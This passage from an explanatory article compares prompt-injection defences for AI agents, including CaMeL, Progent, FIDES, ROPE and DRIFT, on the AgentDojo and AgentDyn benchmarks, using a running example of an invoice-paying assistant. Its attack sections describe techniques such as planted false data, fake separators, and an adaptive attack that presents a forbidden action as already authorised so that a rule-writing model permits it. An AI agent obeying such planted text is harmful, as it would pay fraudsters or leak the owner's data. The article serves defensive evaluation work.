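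Fewer prompts can mean that more depends on each one. If a fraudster has hidden an eleventh job in the email, a user who endorses the whole message authorises that job too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will stop harmful actions when asked to approve them, but Anthropic's testers mostly didn't. Kolluri and colleagues also left out a similar shortcut for secrets, because whether to reveal private information depends too much on the situation for one approval to cover every case. The owner would therefore approve the bookkeeper's message itself, including the balance.

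### Four approvers and one new supplier

A fraudster who heard about the storm could send a bill identical to the roofer's except for the account number. The two-world proof shows that no approver can tell the two apart from the bill alone, so the decision has to rest on what else the approver knows, which differs between the possible approvers.

| Approver | What it can use besides the bill | Likely mistake |
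|---|---|---|
| a fixed rule that permits only registered accounts | the register | it refuses the genuine roofer as well as the fraudster |
| a restricted model | the owner's request and the proposed payment | it takes "pay the week's invoices" as consent to pay someone new |
| the owner | her memory of ordering the repair | she recognises the job and overlooks a false account number, or approves out of habit |
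| the administrator who keeps the register | a call to the roofer on a number found independently | they register a false account, and every later payment to it passes the check |

The fixed rule causes the least harm when it is wrong, usually a late payment. The restricted model has the least information, because a design that hides the bill from it also hides where the account number came from. Only the owner knows whether anyone repaired the roof, but she probably doesn't know the roofer's account number. The administrator can check the number but may not know about the repair, and the administrator's mistakes last longest.

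The company can divide the decision accordingly. The owner confirms the job and the price, the finance director checks the account by phone and adds it to the register, and the monitor then allows the payment under its ordinary rule. *Trident* enforces a similar division. It blocks payments to accounts outside the administrator's lists, even if the user approves them. The roofer may wait a day or two for the first payment, but later bills below €5,000 need no exception.

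## Testing whether a protected agent is secure and useful

A company choosing between these systems needs to know both how often attacks still succeed and how much ordinary work the agent still finishes. An accounts assistant that refused every payment would never pay a fraudster, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counted only successful attacks.

Most researchers measure both with AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. The original version has 97 user tasks. It pairs each task with every attacker's goal for the same workplace, which gives 629 combinations:

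| Simulated workplace | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| office, with mail, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| team chat | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| bank account | 16 | 9 | 144 |

Later versions have more goals, which is why the tests of FORGE and multi-CaMeL had 949 attacked runs.

### How AgentDojo scores a run

One task is to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt". The agent has to read the file and send the money. In an attacked run, the test software inserts the attacker's text into the bill. Fixed code then inspects the simulated bank account to see which transfers took place, so, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out, no model has to judge the outcome. Researchers usually report three rates:

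- utility = tasks completed ÷ tasks attempted, with no attack present
- utility under attack = user tasks completed ÷ attacked runs
- attack success rate = attacker's goals achieved ÷ attacked runs

An agent can achieve both the user's goal and the attacker's in the same run, for example by paying the user's bill and also sending money to a fraudster. It can also achieve neither. When many runs achieve neither, a low attack success rate may only mean that the agent is weak. Ma and colleagues left the office tasks out of their study because 52.9 percent of runs on them achieved neither goal.

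### What the benchmark leaves out

AgentDojo doesn't require a fixed set of attacks because attackers keep inventing new ones, according to Invariant Labs, a company that helped develop it. But most researchers use the same attack, a message that claims to come from the user and asks the agent to do something else first. *AgentDojo* described its attacks as relatively simple, and many newer models ignore this one. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it succeeded against an unprotected Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 percent of runs, so almost any defence tested with that model would appear excellent.

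An agent that resists planted instructions can still be fooled by planted false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compared the two kinds of attack on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. Without any added defence, planted instructions succeeded in 0.2 percent of 935 cases, while false data succeeded in 49.1 percent of 108. CaMeL with its policies turned off let through 25.0 percent of the false-data attacks, because fake separators in the text made the isolated model extract the wrong values. CaMeL's normal policies lowered this only to 23.1 percent, while its strict mode stopped all the false-data attacks.

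The tasks favour systems that plan everything in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, find that only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information, and Xiang and colleagues make the same criticism. Being unable to change its plan would therefore lower an agent's score by at most 6 ÷ 97, or about 6 percentage points. The simulated files and messages also contain few instructions that the agent needs to follow, so a defence can ignore all instructions in them with almost no loss of usefulness.

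The vague requests that attackers exploit most easily are rare too. Only four of the 57 tasks that Ma and colleagues used leave the choice of action to a document.

### The published scores side by side

The best-known results for four systems come from quite different tests. Narisetty and colleagues take the CaMeL and Progent figures from those systems' own papers but found no comparable headline figure for FIDES. The FIDES figures here come from Kolluri and colleagues' later comparison with Prudentia.

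| System | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% unprotected | the model o3, under attack; no successful attacks of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop |
| Progent | attack success cut from 39.9% to 1.0% | fixed attacks; a model writes the rules |
| FIDES | 75.7% of tasks completed, with 36.8 approvals in total | the model o4-mini; assumes that users stop harmful actions |
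| LLMbda's agent | 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded; 65 to 75% of tasks completed | banking tasks only; three models, each tested three times |

A company can't use these figures to rank the systems, because CaMeL's result measures completed work and Progent's measures successful attacks. It would need both measurements for each system. The unprotected agents also differed. Progent's had an attack success rate of 39.9 percent before protection, while an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 would have started near zero.

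A test with many attacks can also be easier than it looks. Garby and colleagues, who built LLMbda's agent, divided the 144 banking combinations into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool that a plan for the user's task would never include, so planning before reading is normally enough to stop it. Only the other 47 test the information-flow rules. With three models and three repetitions, 423 of the 1,296 runs were therefore informative.

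Garby and colleagues calculate that even a perfect score on 47 combinations is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.6 percent for attacks of that kind. Their agent's two failures, both with GPT-5.2, involved the same task and the same attack. That attack worked in two of its three attempts, which is a more useful warning than the average of 0.15 percent.

### What happens when CaMeL's policies are on

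CaMeL protects an agent in two ways. It plans before reading untrusted text, and it checks each tool call against a policy. Researchers can test it with the second part turned off, and Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks both ways:

| System | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
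| LLMbda's agent, checks always on | 75.0% | 64.6% |

Switching on the checks roughly halved CaMeL's utility. Each percentage comes from only 16 tasks, attempted three times each, and the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so the differences between LLMbda's agent and CaMeL without checks mean little.

The drop in CaMeL's score is more convincing because Ma and colleagues independently got nearly the same result. With CaMeL's original policies, agents built on five different models each completed six or seven of the 16 banking tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 15 without protection and six with CaMeL. A better model evidently doesn't help much, which suggests that the policies rule out the other tasks. CaMeL's payment policy accepts only recipients the user has named, but Ma and colleagues count 12 of the 16 tasks in which outside content determines some detail of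 the action or the whole action.

LLMbda's agent avoids much of this loss because its planner can endorse certain data before the program reads it. When Garby and colleagues removed that ability, task completion fell from 75.0 to 62.5 percent with one model and from 64.6 to 54.2 percent with another. Other strict systems have the same difficulty. TypeGuard, which checks an agent's program before running it, reportedly completed 15 of 21 team-chat tasks without policies and eight with them. CaMeL reportedly completed seven under the same conditions.

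Some studies also use the name CaMeL for a partial copy. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a "CaMeL-style" filter for commands because adapting the full system was too much work. The filter did not measurably improve security, but the paper limits that conclusion to its own adaptation. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) wrote new policies for CaMeL and labelled each field of a tool's result separately. Scores from either study reflect these choices as much as CaMeL's design.

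### Attacks that several systems let through

The few attacks that succeed against systems of this kind are often the same ones. Garby and colleagues traced the failures of their own agent and compared them with those reported for CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT, a system that uses a programming language's type checker to control where data may go. Two cases recur:

| Attack | Where it appears | What happens |
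|---|---|---|
| a payment that a document dictates | LLMbda's agent, CaMeL | the user asks the agent to pay as a file instructs, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents |
| a planted hotel review | CaMeL, FIDES, TACIT | the agent quotes the review to the user, and the scoring code finds the attacker's words in the answer |

Garby and colleagues think these cases show a limit of information-flow defences, because recognising the harm would require understanding the text. That explanation fits the first case better than the second, which is mostly a flaw in the benchmark. Someone who asks for hotel reviews may well want to read them word for word, and the scoring code can't distinguish a quotation from a recommendation. The review could still mislead the user, but an agent that quotes it accurately and names its author has done nothing wrong.

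The same flaw may affect other results. Ma and colleagues recorded successful attacks against CaMeL only in travel tasks, and none in banking or team chat with any of the five models.

Information-flow control can stop the payment attack, but the case still shows a limit. When LLMbda's agent couldn't endorse untrusted data, it blocked every payment the attack attempted and also the genuine payments the user had asked for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's two-world proof applies here too, because a genuine file and a forged one may look alike.

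The benchmark gives the agent no independent way to check the payee, so the agent can only trust whoever wrote the file or refuse the task. This makes the problem harder than it would be in a well-run office. A test that included a supplier register would show whether a system can use the register to block forged payments and still make genuine ones.

### Attacks designed to beat the controls

Adaptive attacks had already broken most defences that rely on the model or on detecting malicious text. Narisetty and colleagues warned that researchers had tested controls outside the model mainly against fixed attacks, the kind of test that had made the earlier defences look strong. They chose to attack Progent, whose weak point is a language model that can revise the rules after reading tool results.

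The attack text presented the forbidden action as a harmless step that someone had already authorised, to get the rule-writing model to allow it so that the fixed check would let it through. The experiment used eight user tasks from each of three workplaces, and the whole experiment was run three times.

| Workplace | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
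| bank account | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one overall. It did better in banking, but only by about four runs out of 216. The office tasks don't test Progent's protection, since the agent ignored the attacks in them even without it. Without the office tasks, the averages are 38.7, 6.4 and 4.0 percent.

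This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. They tried only one attack template, which they wrote by hand and didn't improve automatically. They suspect that its mild wording made the agent less likely to obey, which would lower the attack's success rate with or without Progent. They also didn't try to reach the attacker's goal using only actions that the rules already allowed. In this setting, Progent reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

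Ma and colleagues later tested four such systems with an automated attacker. A language model starts with known attack texts and sees only how often each one worked. It guesses what kind of defence is in place, writes a new text, and repeats this for six rounds. Each text has to work for several different user requests, since a real attacker rarely knows what the user will ask. The results for GPT-4o-mini, the model they found easiest to attack, were:

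| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard, which filters suspicious text | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT, which plans the tool calls and has a model review changes | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE, which checks where sensitive values came from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
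| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |

The filter lost its perfect score once the attacker could adapt. DRIFT's attack success rate more than doubled with all five models, probably because DRIFT, like the filter, relies on a model to judge text during the run. CaMeL and ROPE track where values come from, so rewording an attack does little to help it succeed, provided the policy is correct. CaMeL's attack success rate never exceeded 1.8 percent with any model, but it completed the fewest tasks with four of the five.

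These rates are lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve. The attacker had only six rounds, and for Progent and DRIFT it practised against a different helper model from the one in the final test. The researchers also barred it from reusing known attacks, even when one would have worked better than a new one. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers far more knowledge and computing power, but they tested none of these four systems.

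### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test the kind of work that AgentDojo mostly leaves out. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 combinations of task and attack. Every task requires the agent to change its plan along the way, and every one includes at least one outside instruction that the agent should follow, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. The table shows the share completed when no attack was present:

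| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With these models, no more than 3.1 percent of attacks succeeded against any of the three defences. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, even when there was no attack. It fixes its program before the agent learns what the task requires. Progent can revise its rules, but with more than 30 tools to consider, it often blocked a tool that the agent needed later. These mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

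Two features of the test made the results worse than they might be in practice. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, although CaMeL's designers expect users to approve some exceptions. They also chose only tasks that need a new plan, so a system with a fixed plan was bound to fail. The AgentDyn results therefore overstate the weakness of fixed plans, by about as much as the AgentDojo results understate it.

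A company's own work probably lies between the two. Suppose CaMeL completes 77 percent of the tasks it can plan and none of the others. If 30 percent of the company's tasks need a new plan, CaMeL would complete about 54 percent of all the tasks (0.7 × 77). An assistant that pays invoices every Friday would probably do better, and an agent that fixes programs would do worse.

ROPE keeps untrusted data under control without requiring the agent to plan its steps in advance. It lets the agent choose its steps freely and intervenes only when a sensitive value, such as a payee, comes from outside content. When Ma and colleagues ran AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, an agent protected by ROPE completed 43.3 percent of the tasks, compared with 46.7 percent for an unprotected agent, and their adaptive attack succeeded only 2.9 percent of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell further, from 36.7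 percent without protection to 25.0 percent with ROPE. Ma and several of these colleagues also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

### When real attacks are rare

About half the combinations in a benchmark may be attacks, or nearly all of them. In everyday work, most runs are harmless, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a monitor catches every attack and wrongly blocks 4.7 percent of harmless runs, the false alarm rate that Sistla and colleagues measured for Tether. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, then 1,000 runs produce on average

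- real attacks blocked: 1
- harmless runs blocked: 999 × 0.047 ≈ 47

Only about one block in 48 is a real attack. In general, if r is the share of runs that are attacks, d the share of attacks detected and f the false alarm rate, the share of blocks that are real attacks is

rd ÷ (rd + (1 − r)f)

| Attacks | Real attacks among blocked runs |
|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | about 1 in 6 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | about 1 in 48 |
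| 1 run in 10,000 | about 1 in 471 |

The detection rate, d, is already 100 percent, so better detection can't improve these numbers. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent for half of the blocks to stop real attacks.

How much false alarms matter depends on the number of runs. An accounts assistant that works once a week would cause two or three false alarms a year, which the owner could easily check. A company with 1,000 runs a day would have 47 false alarms a day, and its staff might start approving them without looking. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If these staff refused real attacks at the same rate, a monitor that detected every attack but let staff override it would stop only about one attack in seven.

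An evaluation should report the causes of false alarms as well as their rate, because false alarms with a common cause are easier to deal with. For example, if most of them come from installing the same software, one new rule could remove them.

### What a careful evaluation reports

For the accounts assistant, a useful evaluation would cover the following:

| What to report | What it should include |
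|---|---|
| scope | which tools and kinds of attack the test covers, and how many runs the testers left out and why |
| policy author | who wrote the rules, whether they had already seen the test tasks, and whether every check was on |
| attacker's knowledge | whether the attackers knew the policy, the software and the wording of the owner's request |
| attempts allowed | how many tries they had for each task, and the share of tasks they broke after one try, ten tries and all of them |
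| utility | tasks completed with and without protection by the same model, with separate figures for tasks that need a new plan |
| approvals per task | how often the assistant asked the owner, and how many planted frauds real reviewers caught |
| blocked benign runs | the number out of all harmless runs, the cause of each block, and how common the company expects attacks to be |
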